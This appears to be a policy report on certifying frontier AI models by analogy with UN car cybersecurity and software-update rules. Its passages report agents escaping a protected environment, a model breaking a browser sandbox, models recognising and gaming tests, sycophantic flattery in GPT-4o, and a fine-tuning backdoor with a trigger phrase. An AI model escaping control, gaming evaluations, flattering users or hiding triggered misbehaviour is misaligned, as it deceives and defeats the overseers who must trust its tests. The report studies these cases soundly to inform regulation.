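The CSMS certificate gets most of its force from the vehicle approvals that depend on it. An AI law that kept only the certificate would need to give it force in another way, for example by forbidding uncertified companies to train or release frontier models. None of the laws in the table does so.

If it certified only the developer, the authority would also lose a way to check its own audits. When a technical service tests a car, it learns something about the manufacturer's processes, and a failure may mean that the auditors of those processes were too lenient. Auditors who examine only an AI developer's procedures have no such check, although they could recover much of it by testing some of the developer's models without warning.

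Customers also learn little about a product from a certificate for the company. A hospital choosing between Heron as a chat service and Heron as an agent would learn from Calder's certificate that the company is well run, but not that the agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in web pages.

Sanctions are another problem. If the authority can act only against the company's certificate, it can't act against one unsafe model without threatening every model the company sells. Officials might tolerate the unsafe model instead. A law can avoid this by letting them act against a single model, as the EU's AI Act does and the FRONTIER Act would.

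The burden of proof, which R155 places on the carmaker, is harder to restore. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk before suspending a model, and people could be using the model while officials gathered the evidence. Better audits would shorten that period, but the developer would not have to make its case before release unless someone had the power to hold the model back, as the MONITOR Act proposes.

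## The case against certifying models at all

Some critics think governments should not issue this kind of certificate for frontier models at all, though their reasons are almost opposite. Some consider certification too demanding and aimed at the wrong thing, because nobody can judge a general-purpose model apart from its use. Others consider it too weak, because nobody can yet show that a more capable model is safe, and an official certificate would make building one look respectable.

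### Safety depends on the use

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may look like an ordinary reminder about a deadline. A model asked to write that text is not given the malicious page behind the link. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. If one request in 10,000 came from a criminal, that policy would turn away 9,999 honest users for each criminal it stopped.

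Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work. Someone spreading disinformation could have the model summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They therefore think that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it and in what setting.

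One of their exceptions is sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. They write mainly about misuse and think their argument is weaker for accidents and for attacks such as instructions hidden in a web page. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements do not help anyone choose.

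Cullen's reply seems right, and the spread of agents has strengthened it. An agent that picks the victim, writes the email, takes over the account and hides the traces has information about nearly the whole crime and could in principle refuse, whereas a model that writes only the email has little of that information. Some recent incidents also involved no malicious user. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with one from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI escaped a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. The agents acted without human control, so knowing more about a user's purpose would not have prevented the attack.

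Most of this argument doesn't apply to R155, because it certifies something narrow. A carmaker must show that it has protected a car against hackers, but not that nobody could use the car in a robbery. A certificate for a model could be equally narrow, covering, for example, hidden instructions and the theft of weights. It would leave out phishing and much of the biological risk, and the authority would have to say so.

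A general-purpose model also lacks the defined function that a car has. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that can only answer whether a picture shows a hot dog. An authority could easily certify that system, however intelligent the model inside it, because it can do nothing else. But customers pay for a frontier model because it has no such restriction. An authority could approve an agent with a fixed list of tools, but every customer that added a tool would create a system that nobody had examined. This problem is much smaller under R155.

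### No agreed standard

The European Commission has written specifications for evaluating medical tests, such as those for HIV. They set the number of experiments, who should carry out the test, what to measure and the score the test must reach. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) found nothing comparable for AI. The Commission's research centre had assessed eight promising AI standards and rated them all middling or poor in maturity and detail. IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-related software, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems because engineers cannot check it piece by piece as they check ordinary code.

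The gap remained in June 2026 for the gravest risks. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI's proposed federal rules lacked, among other methods, any agreed way to measure loss of control, progress towards AI that improves itself, or a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The proposal also did not define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term.

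Regulators do not always need a finished standard first, since they adopted R155 fourteen months before the final text of ISO/SAE 21434 was published. R155 still sets no numerical limit on risk, though its audits of the manufacturer's processes partly make up for this. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that many AI standards also focus on management and transparency and are vague about technical requirements.

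However, carmakers in 2020 already had defences that engineers knew how to check, such as those against forged updates. No defence has proven reliable against a model that behaves better when it detects a test. Model certification therefore has a problem that R155 does not, in addition to the lack of numbers they share.

A missing standard is also not clearly a reason against requiring approval. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* imagines a metal rod for a car. The rod is equally strong whether or not a safety standard for it exists, but the commenter would think it foolish to use it without one. By this reasoning, the lack of a standard is a reason to hold back the product, which favours stopping development over releasing models without approval.

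### Large firms and capture

Approval could protect the largest developers from competition. OpenAI promises in its proposal to avoid unnecessary barriers for startups, but Khan replies that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier. How much this matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays. The fee may be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but a delay of several months could ruin a company with one product and little cash.

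R155 also imposes costs on carmakers, and the EU gave makers of small-series vehicles more time to comply. An AI law could make a similar allowance for small developers, but it would be harder to justify. A carmaker that sells few cars puts few drivers at risk, while a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a more serious worry. Under OpenAI's proposal, the government's testing body, CAISI, would develop its measurement methods with the companies it measures. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. OpenAI also limits "safety" to catastrophic risks, which leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Khan considers this defensible but convenient for the company, because the omitted harms account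 for most of the continuing costs of compliance.

However, industry is not united behind approval. Anthropic proposed in June that the government should be able to block or reverse releases that fail its tests, while OpenAI's evaluator could not block anything. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, opposed even the licensed auditors in a June draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. It said the auditors could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). If approval simply benefited established companies, they would probably disagree less about how strict it should be.

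Carmakers can influence R155 too. They choose which authority to apply to, and their industry associations argue for changes to the text. But there are many carmakers, and one country's authority can challenge an approval granted by another. Frontier AI has roughly five leading American developers. They would probably all deal with a single agency, and they know far more than it does. Regulatory capture therefore seems more likely for models. Khan suggests public consultation and a stated reason for each change to the rules. Because there are so few developers, government staff could also do the assessments themselves. Khan thinks this might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry.

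### What the first camp wants instead

One alternative is to regulate how models are used. The EU's AI Act has requirements for AI systems in high-risk settings such as education and medical devices, where an assessor knows what the product is supposed to do. A hospital's diagnostic tool would have to meet those requirements even if the model inside it needed no approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, they would rely on email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Anyone who hosts a model would also have to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. Monitoring is easier than building safety into the model, because an investigator can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, while the model must judge each request as it arrives.

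Narayanan and Kapoor would still test models before release, but because any model can be misused, the tests would aim to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer that found its model could run a whole hacking campaign might be unable to prevent that use, and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

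They are less confident about liability. They believe that developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses because developers profit from the good ones, but they admit that no legal tool exists to enforce this. They also accept that defences outside the model place a large burden on everyone else.

This programme suits phishing, because email scanners already exist and society can survive the messages they miss, but it suits a biological attack badly, because nothing like a scanner can stop a new pathogen. Rules for particular uses would also have done little about the agents that escaped from OpenAI, because the danger arose inside the company before any customer was involved. Outside testers would need much the same access as an approval authority, so part of the programme would work alongside certification as well as in place of it.

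### A certificate nobody can justify

Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that approval before release would come too late for advanced AI, because a sufficiently capable model could escape its test environment during development.

Korzekwa's other argument is that testing cannot reliably show how an advanced model will behave afterwards. In one example, a researcher wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and passed it by not reproducing while it lasted, though they were far simpler than a frontier model and had no intention to deceive anyone.

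If Korzekwa is right, a certificate could do harm by persuading people that a model has passed checks that nobody can actually perform. It could also lend legitimacy to frontier AI development as a whole. AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme, made a similar complaint about that year's international AI summit in Britain, likening it to "safety washing". A certificate would lend more legitimacy than a summit, because a developer could tell investors and courts that the state had approved its model.

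The charge of false assurance also applies to R155. An authority tests only a sample of a car's defences, and a newly published attack can make last year's assessment wrong. People tolerate this because carmakers can update or recall cars, and because even a severe attack on one type of car would do limited harm. The second camp fears that AI could do unlimited and irreversible harm, so its case depends on both how poor the tests are and how bad the worst outcome could be. Korzekwa still thinks product rules may be useful as part of a wider policy.

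### The proposals for a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they point out that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards. They say none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise.

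Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developing it could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced permitted systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Those systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders and Casar therefore reject certification only for superintelligence, which they would ban permanently.

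On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They allege that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", and that developing them anyway breaks California's unfair competition law. The nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products as inevitable (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Supporters of type approval start from the same principle, but they also think a maker can sometimes show that its product is safe enough, a step the lawsuit does not include.

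The plaintiffs want a court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued, and from letting AI direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A day after they sued, no court had ruled on the request.

### A halt also needs tests

Both proposals depend on measurement, which their supporters say is unreliable. If a new model were better at mathematics but worse at hacking than the old one, a judge would have to decide whether it was more capable. The bill has a similar problem. It would ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the sponsors as saying that current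 models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the bill would outlaw models that people already use.

Measuring capability is still easier than proving safety. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the tester knows it can, but a model that fails may succeed another day. Tests therefore have to prove less to trigger a ban based on demonstrated abilities than to support a certificate. The ban would miss abilities that testers failed to bring out, but it would not certify any model as safe. The bill also covers internal use, so it would address Korzekwa's point that harm can come before release.

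The worry about legitimacy is harder to settle because it depends on what would happen without a certificate. An authority able to refuse approval would restrain American developers more than current law does. But if a halt were politically possible, a certificate might weaken the pressure for one. In September, Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, and Casar hopes to pass a narrower ban on AI that improves itself. Even a successful American ban would leave other countries free to continue, which is why the bill directs the government to seek international agreements.

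In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Unless a court or an authority steps in, OpenAI will decide for itself when those safeguards are good enough.

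## When an update makes a new model

An approval covers a product as it was at one point in time, but developers keep changing their models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in less than a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A six-week review of each update would have kept OpenAI waiting for a total of 30 weeks, but without any reviews the approval would have described a model that no longer existed. Carmakers also change approved products, though less often, and R156, the companion regulation to R155, governs their software updates.

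### The certificate, the number and the register

R156 applies to vehicles that permit software updates. Under the original text (UN, 2021), the manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system (SUMS), the processes by which it prepares, checks and records updates. It then applies for approval of each vehicle type. The certificate lasts up to three years. If it expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid (paragraph 6.10), whereas under R155 the expiry of a certificate counts as a modification of the vehicle approvals. The closest engineering standard is ISO 24089, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency.

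Much of a SUMS is record-keeping. The manufacturer must be able to identify every version of the software in an approved system and the relevant hardware. It also keeps a hash or similar data for each version. Before an update, it must know which other systems depend on the one it is changing, which cars should get the update, and whether the update is compatible with the last known configuration of those cars.

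An approved system may run software on several control units, but the manufacturer can give all the software relevant to one approval a single identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. A presentation from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021) shows that each regulation has its own identifier, so the one for steering, under Regulation No. 79, is R79SWIN. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and their hashes before and after every update, which it must be able to give to authorities. Inspectors can read the identifier through the car's standard diagnostic port.

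The RXSWIN identifies what the authority has accepted, so it changes only when new software leads to an extended or new approval (7.2.1.2.1). If an engineer corrects a typing error in a comment on a steering setting, the hash, which identifies the exact code, may change, but the RXSWIN does not. An approved frontier model would need both kinds of identifier, because any fine-tuning changes the hash of the weights, even if it changes nothing important.

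For every update, the manufacturer must assess and record:

- whether it changes any parameter that defines an approved system or that the authority used to approve it (7.1.1.8)
- whether it adds, alters or enables functions that were absent or switched off at approval, including whether the approval documents need changing, whether the test results still cover the vehicle, and whether the change affects the approval (7.1.1.9)
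- whether it affects any other system needed for safe operation, or changes what the vehicle could do when its owner registered it (7.1.1.10)

These questions compare the updated car with the car as approved or registered, not with the previous software version. Otherwise a manufacturer could turn one car into a very different one through a series of changes that each looked minor.

As under paragraph 8 of R155, the manufacturer is the first to judge its own changes. But it must also record the purpose of each update, the systems the update may affect and whether the manufacturer sought approval, so that an auditor can later find any misjudgment.

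### Two updates to one car

Suppose a carmaker redesigns the music player on a car's central screen, which also shows the car's speed. Another UN regulation covers speedometers. While checking for connections between systems, the engineers find that the new player delays the speed display by half a second when it loads a long playlist. They fix the delay by reserving some processor time for the speed display.

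The carmaker records that the update alters a function of the car. But no approved function has changed, the documents are still accurate, and the test results still hold. The carmaker can therefore send the update without asking the authority, and every RXSWIN stays the same.

The same carmaker then wants its lane-keeping system to steer more sharply in bends, and steering is an approved function. The approval documents give the system's maximum sideways acceleration as 2 metres per second squared, and the technical service tested it at that value. The new software allows 2.5, so the documents are now wrong and the tests no longer cover the car.

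The carmaker notifies the authority, which can either decide that the car still complies or require a further test report. In this case, the authority has the technical service test the car at the new limit and then extends the approval. The carmaker issues a new R79SWIN and enters the new versions and hashes in the register. A car must have enough power to complete the update before it starts installing it. If the installation fails, the car must return to the old software or enter a safe state. Cars that have not yet installed the update keep the old R79SWIN.

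These decisions were fairly easy because engineers know which software steers the car and which plays music. They could find and test even the connection through the shared screen.

### The disputes over RXSWIN

The original RXSWIN rules apply only to vehicle types that use RXSWINs. A proposal in April 2024 would have made RXSWINs compulsory and let countries phase out new registrations of vehicles without them by 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2024). UNECE's vehicle forum adopted revised RXSWIN rules, called the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs recorded 42 votes in favour and none against.

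The vote left open how the rules should be interpreted. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper on this question. Under the paper's interpretation, a carmaker that updates registered cars must assign an RXSWIN for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no software updates for the system that approval covers. The paper also proposes that carmakers no longer redeclare their software versions after each change, because the amended regulations would already require them to declare the software.

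France has led an effort to write RXSWINs into the individual regulations on brakes, steering, driver assistance and other systems. In February 2026, OICA, the international carmakers' association, doubted that this would add anything. It was concerned about circular references, in which R156 would point to the steering rules and the steering rules back to R156, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). The task force has since decided to leave R155 out of the package. Another proposal would drop a requirement for automated lane-keeping and driver assistance systems to meet the 01 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*. In September the working party included the revised text in the papers for its next session.

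The trouble comes partly from the 1958 Agreement, whose procedures centre on the moment a vehicle goes on sale. Under R156, a carmaker may have to show that a car also complied at several later dates. A UK proposal for numbering software update approvals was still under discussion in May. The package of amendments would also let a carmaker get separate approvals for the software in new cars and those already on the road. This would help when a new steering rule applies to this year's cars but not to five-year-old ones that still receive updates.

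Japan has asked whether authorities other than the one that granted an approval may see the carmaker's register, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Questions concerning RxSWIN procedures*. If they may not, a country that accepts a foreign approval can read a car's number but cannot check which software it refers to. A hospital or foreign regulator would have the same difficulty with a frontier model's version number. Several versions of a model are often in use at once, because business customers may keep an old one after the developer releases a new one.

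### Four changes to Heron

No authority has applied R156's questions to a frontier model, so the comparison below is this report's own. It again uses Calder, the invented developer whose model, Heron, is approved both as a chat service and as an agent that can run commands.

| Change | Do the approval documents need changing? | Do the test results still hold? | Does it affect approved functions? |
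|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Yes, if they contain the prompt | Uncertain for the whole service | Possibly any of them |
| Looser biology filter | Yes | Only for Heron without filters | Yes, a listed defence |
| Fine-tuning for code | Yes, because the hash changes | Uncertain for all of them | Possibly any of them |
| Connection to email | Yes, because Heron has a new interface | Only for the tools already tested | Yes, Heron can act in a new way |

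#### The system prompt

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Calder adds a sentence telling Heron to answer directly and leave out needless warnings. Heron's weights stay the same, so the hash does too. But Heron may now also leave out a warning about mixing two medicines. Calder cannot tell this by rereading the sentence, but it can rerun its automatic tests overnight. Requiring Calder to retest and keep the results seems more sensible here than requiring it to wait for an official decision.

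#### The filter

Calder discovers that its biology filter blocks one in 50 honest questions from students, so it decides to make the filter less strict. This change is the most like the steering update, because it alters a documented setting of a known defence, and Calder should wait for the authority's decision before making it. If attackers had found a way past the filter and Calder wanted to tighten it, Calder should act first and report afterwards. In both cases the tests of Heron without filters remain valid, which is a good reason to test the model and its defences separately.

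#### Fine-tuning

Calder trains Heron further so that it writes better code. Heron uses the same weights to write code, refuse help with weapons and decide whether to follow an instruction on a web page, so the training may also affect the other two functions. An engineer who changes a car's steering software can list the functions that use it, but Calder has no list of the functions that its training changed.

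#### The tool connection

Calder connects the agent to customers' email. The weights, the prompt and the filters stay the same, so an inspector who looked only at Heron's software would find nothing new. Yet a hidden instruction in a message could now make Heron send confidential files to a stranger. The inspector would catch this change by asking R156's question about functions that were absent at approval.

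*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a version name or a hash soon stops identifying a robot that keeps changing as it learns. It proposes fixing a list of the robot's permissions and calculating the hash from that list instead. The robot could learn freely within its permissions, but a new kind of action, a new body or a new model supplier would need the operator's signature.

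This is a good rule for the email connection if the controlling software correctly recognises what each action will do. Qin and colleagues, who built the system, accept that recognising this is an open problem. Their rule also doesn't address a model that becomes more harmful without gaining new permissions.

### How far a small change can spread

#### OpenAI withdraws an update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it also supported users' delusions.

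OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It also changed memory and added newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

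OpenAI's automatic tests looked good before the release, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because users in the trial liked the new version.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm and showed how strongly a system prompt can affect a model's behavior. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

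If OpenAI had asked R156's questions about the update beforehand, it would probably have found no reason to notify anyone. It expected a fairly subtle change, its test results were good, and it was not trying to change a safety function. R156 relies on the manufacturer to know what an update affects, and OpenAI did not know what this one would affect.

#### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) produced a much stronger effect on purpose in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code without telling the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

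Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than its flaws. In another experiment, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, so a retest without the phrase would have missed the problem. The 20% figure comes from questions chosen because they were likely to reveal bad behavior, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. Still, the experiment shows that a developer cannot limit its retests to the skill it was training.

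#### Retraining an X-ray model

Smaller models can lose old skills as they gain new ones. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained models to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from three American hospitals, then retrained each model on 5,000 images from another hospital. They measured accuracy by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

After a model from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston was retrained at the National Institutes of Health, its score on images from there rose from 0.782 to 0.850, but its score on its own hospital's images fell from 0.878 to 0.610. Across all pairs of hospitals, retraining on average raised scores by 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered them by 0.176 at the original one.

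The usual cause is that a model trained only on new cases forgets what it learned from old ones. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes mixing some of the old cases into the new training as a remedy. Repeating the old tests would reveal this kind of damage. It would not have revealed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, because OpenAI had no existing test for it.

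#### Training that carries over usefully

An update's side effects can also be good. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is a different task from acting well, yet the models' misbehavior in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also reduced misbehavior on it, but separate audits found no matching improvement.

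An authority should therefore keep some of its tests secret and change them between updates. Otherwise a developer could train a model to pass the known tests without fixing its behavior elsewhere. These cases don't show how often routine updates go wrong, since the researchers designed their experiments to look for spread and GPT-4o became well known because it failed.

### Where to draw the line

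#### A share of the training computation

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties for its modification if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. The guidelines treat later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, not as the creation of a new model, but the developer must keep its documents up to date.

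A threshold of one third is far too high to catch the coding experiment. For a model of a given size, training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (fragments of text) it processes. If the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens and the original training used 10 trillion, the fine-tuning took 3 million tokens, or 0.00003% of the original computation, which is about a millionth of the threshold. Changing system prompts, filters or tool connections uses no training computation.

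The Commission chose this threshold to decide who is responsible for a model, not when to test it again. The AI Act has a more suitable rule for high-risk systems, such as some medical tools. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) explains that a provider must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects either compliance with the rules or the system's purpose. This definition is close to R156's questions.

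Ferrario and Hatherley point out that retraining can stay within these limits and still change a system's answers. A doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic tool may then be relying on experience with a version that is no longer in use. Ferrario and Hatherley would tell users only about changes above set thresholds, because users would soon stop reading notices if they got one for every update.

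#### "Substantially modified"

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law does not define the phrase, but a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The phrase is flexible enough to cover a small but dangerous fine-tuning change. However, a developer that expects an update to be subtle, as OpenAI did, would probably not consider it a substantial modification.

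SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set numerical thresholds instead. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A developer can easily check whether fine-tuning meets those thresholds, but the coding experiment would have fallen far below them too.

#### A plan approved in advance

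The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used to require a new submission before a manufacturer could retrain an approved AI device. Wu and colleagues examined 416 such devices, using data up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them, but only six reported retraining on new data. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new prediction task. The FDA's rule gave manufacturers a reason not to retrain outdated models, but it does not fully explain why so few reported doing so, because retraining is also expensive for other reasons.

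In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans. With its first application, a manufacturer can submit a list of planned changes, the method for making them and the tests the new version must pass. As González and colleagues explain, it can then make those changes without another approval. A change that alters the intended use or introduces new risks still needs a full review.

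Calder could propose a plan to fine-tune Heron on code every month. The plan would list the kinds of training data and set a maximum failure rate for each safety test. It would require Calder to repeat every test after each round and keep the previous version ready to restore immediately. Calder could then improve Heron every month while the authority checked its records.

The hard part is deciding what counts as getting worse. González and colleagues note that neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU's AI Act settles this, and they say a manufacturer should state beforehand what it will do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. Calder would have to decide, for example, whether much better coding could justify slightly weaker refusals. The plan should probably not allow such trade-offs for severe risks.

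#### Model families

OpenAI published GPT-3 as eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register such models as a family. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the family's most capable member by, for example, 20% in size, training computation, training data or a measured dangerous capability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the version's name. A model deployed more than two years after the family's first registration would need a new family. Developers would check their entries twice a year.

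This would create a useful public record at little cost, though registering a model would not mean approving it. The 20% rule has a loophole if each version can become the new point of comparison. A developer could double a model's size in four steps of 19% without filing a complete entry for any of them. Each version should be compared with the last one that had a complete entry, much as a car is compared with its approved state under R156.

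#### Which rule catches which change

The table shows whether each rule would have required a new assessment or a full report.

| Change | EU computation threshold | "Substantially modified" | Change control plan | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | Developer decides | Only if outside the plan | No |
| Looser filter | No | Developer decides | Yes, if it adds risk | No |
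| GPT-4o update | No | Probably not | Only with a suitable test | Probably name only |
| Training on insecure code | No | Developer decides | Yes, unless the plan allowed such data | Name only, unless a capability test showed a large rise |
| New tool connection | No | Developer decides | Yes, as a new use | No |

A change control plan is the best of these rules for a frontier model, because it can cover the filters and tools as well as the weights. Calder could make routine changes under its plan and would ask permission before weakening a defence or giving Heron a new way to act. But somebody must write a good plan, and a small authority might have trouble judging one.

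The GPT-4o update might have been released even under a good plan, because nobody had written a test for sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers who felt uneasy about the update, and OpenAI overruled them. The company has since committed to blocking a release on the basis of such judgments, even when the measurements look good. An authority could make that commitment a condition of the plan, then check the records for updates the company released despite a tester's objection.

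## Whether tests before release can find unexpected behavior

OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update because none of its tests checked for sycophancy. An approval authority would face the same problem with every new model. Under R155, a carmaker starts from a list of threats to functions that its engineers designed, and its threat analysis (TARA) assumes an attacker. A frontier model may have abilities or tendencies that nobody specified, and it may cause harm without an attacker. Approval before release is therefore not very useful unless tests can find behavior that nobody knew to look for.

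Tests before release can sometimes find unexpected behavior. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model before release on recently disclosed software flaws, and that the model found two more that nobody had reported. In another test, it broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. The authority learns something definite from positive results like these, but it is much harder to say what it learns when a test finds nothing.

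### What a clean run of tests proves

Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, passed 3,000 trial tasks, which makes a failure rate above one in 1,000 unlikely. The same calculation works for any number n of independent tests without a failure. The 95% bound on the failure rate p comes from:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would be less than one in twenty.

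Even a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures a day for a service that handles 100 million daily requests. The true number could also be zero, and the tests cannot distinguish between the two. Calder, Heron's developer, would need 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

Whether 100,000 failures matter depends on how serious each one is. A model would not be banned for 100,000 clumsy summaries, but even one set of working instructions for a pathogen may be unacceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority publicly set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A statistical tool would then calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate within that range.

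Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show this. Aircraft makers instead rely heavily on evidence about how they designed the software. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, engineers must be able to trace every piece of critical code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code no requirement calls for counts against the applicant even if it works properly. Nobody can trace a neural network's weights this way, because no engineer wrote them to meet a requirement. Zietsman would apply aviation's rules to the documents that instruct an AI system, such as its system prompt. That would be an easy way to check Calder's paperwork, but a model can fail to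 follow even a perfectly written instruction.

Levy and Perl's tool makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often they would lead to a wrong answer. Its estimates were within 1% of the true values on networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. They also demonstrate it on an automatic braking system. However, the authority must first define the range of inputs, which is feasible for slightly altered camera images but impossible for what people might type into a chat service. The tool also doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

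### Why 3,000 tests may count as 59

The 3/n rule assumes that each test is an independent sample of real use. Tests of AI models rarely are.

Suppose Calder wrote 30 scenarios and generated 100 variations of each. If Heron handles one variation well, it will probably handle most of the others well too, so the later ones add little information. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

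effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.5, Calder's 3,000 tests give as much information as about 59 independent tests, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

Calder can't simply drop the variations, because small changes in wording can change how a model responds. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor rewording.

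Suppose Heron refuses 97 out of 100 harmful requests when testers make each request once. If it always fails on the same three, repeating the test will reveal nothing new. But if every request has a 3% chance of getting through each time, testers will find about 26 requests that get through at least once in ten rounds, compared with about three in a single round. A safety authority mainly needs to know how badly a model can behave, so it should repeat each test and vary the wording.

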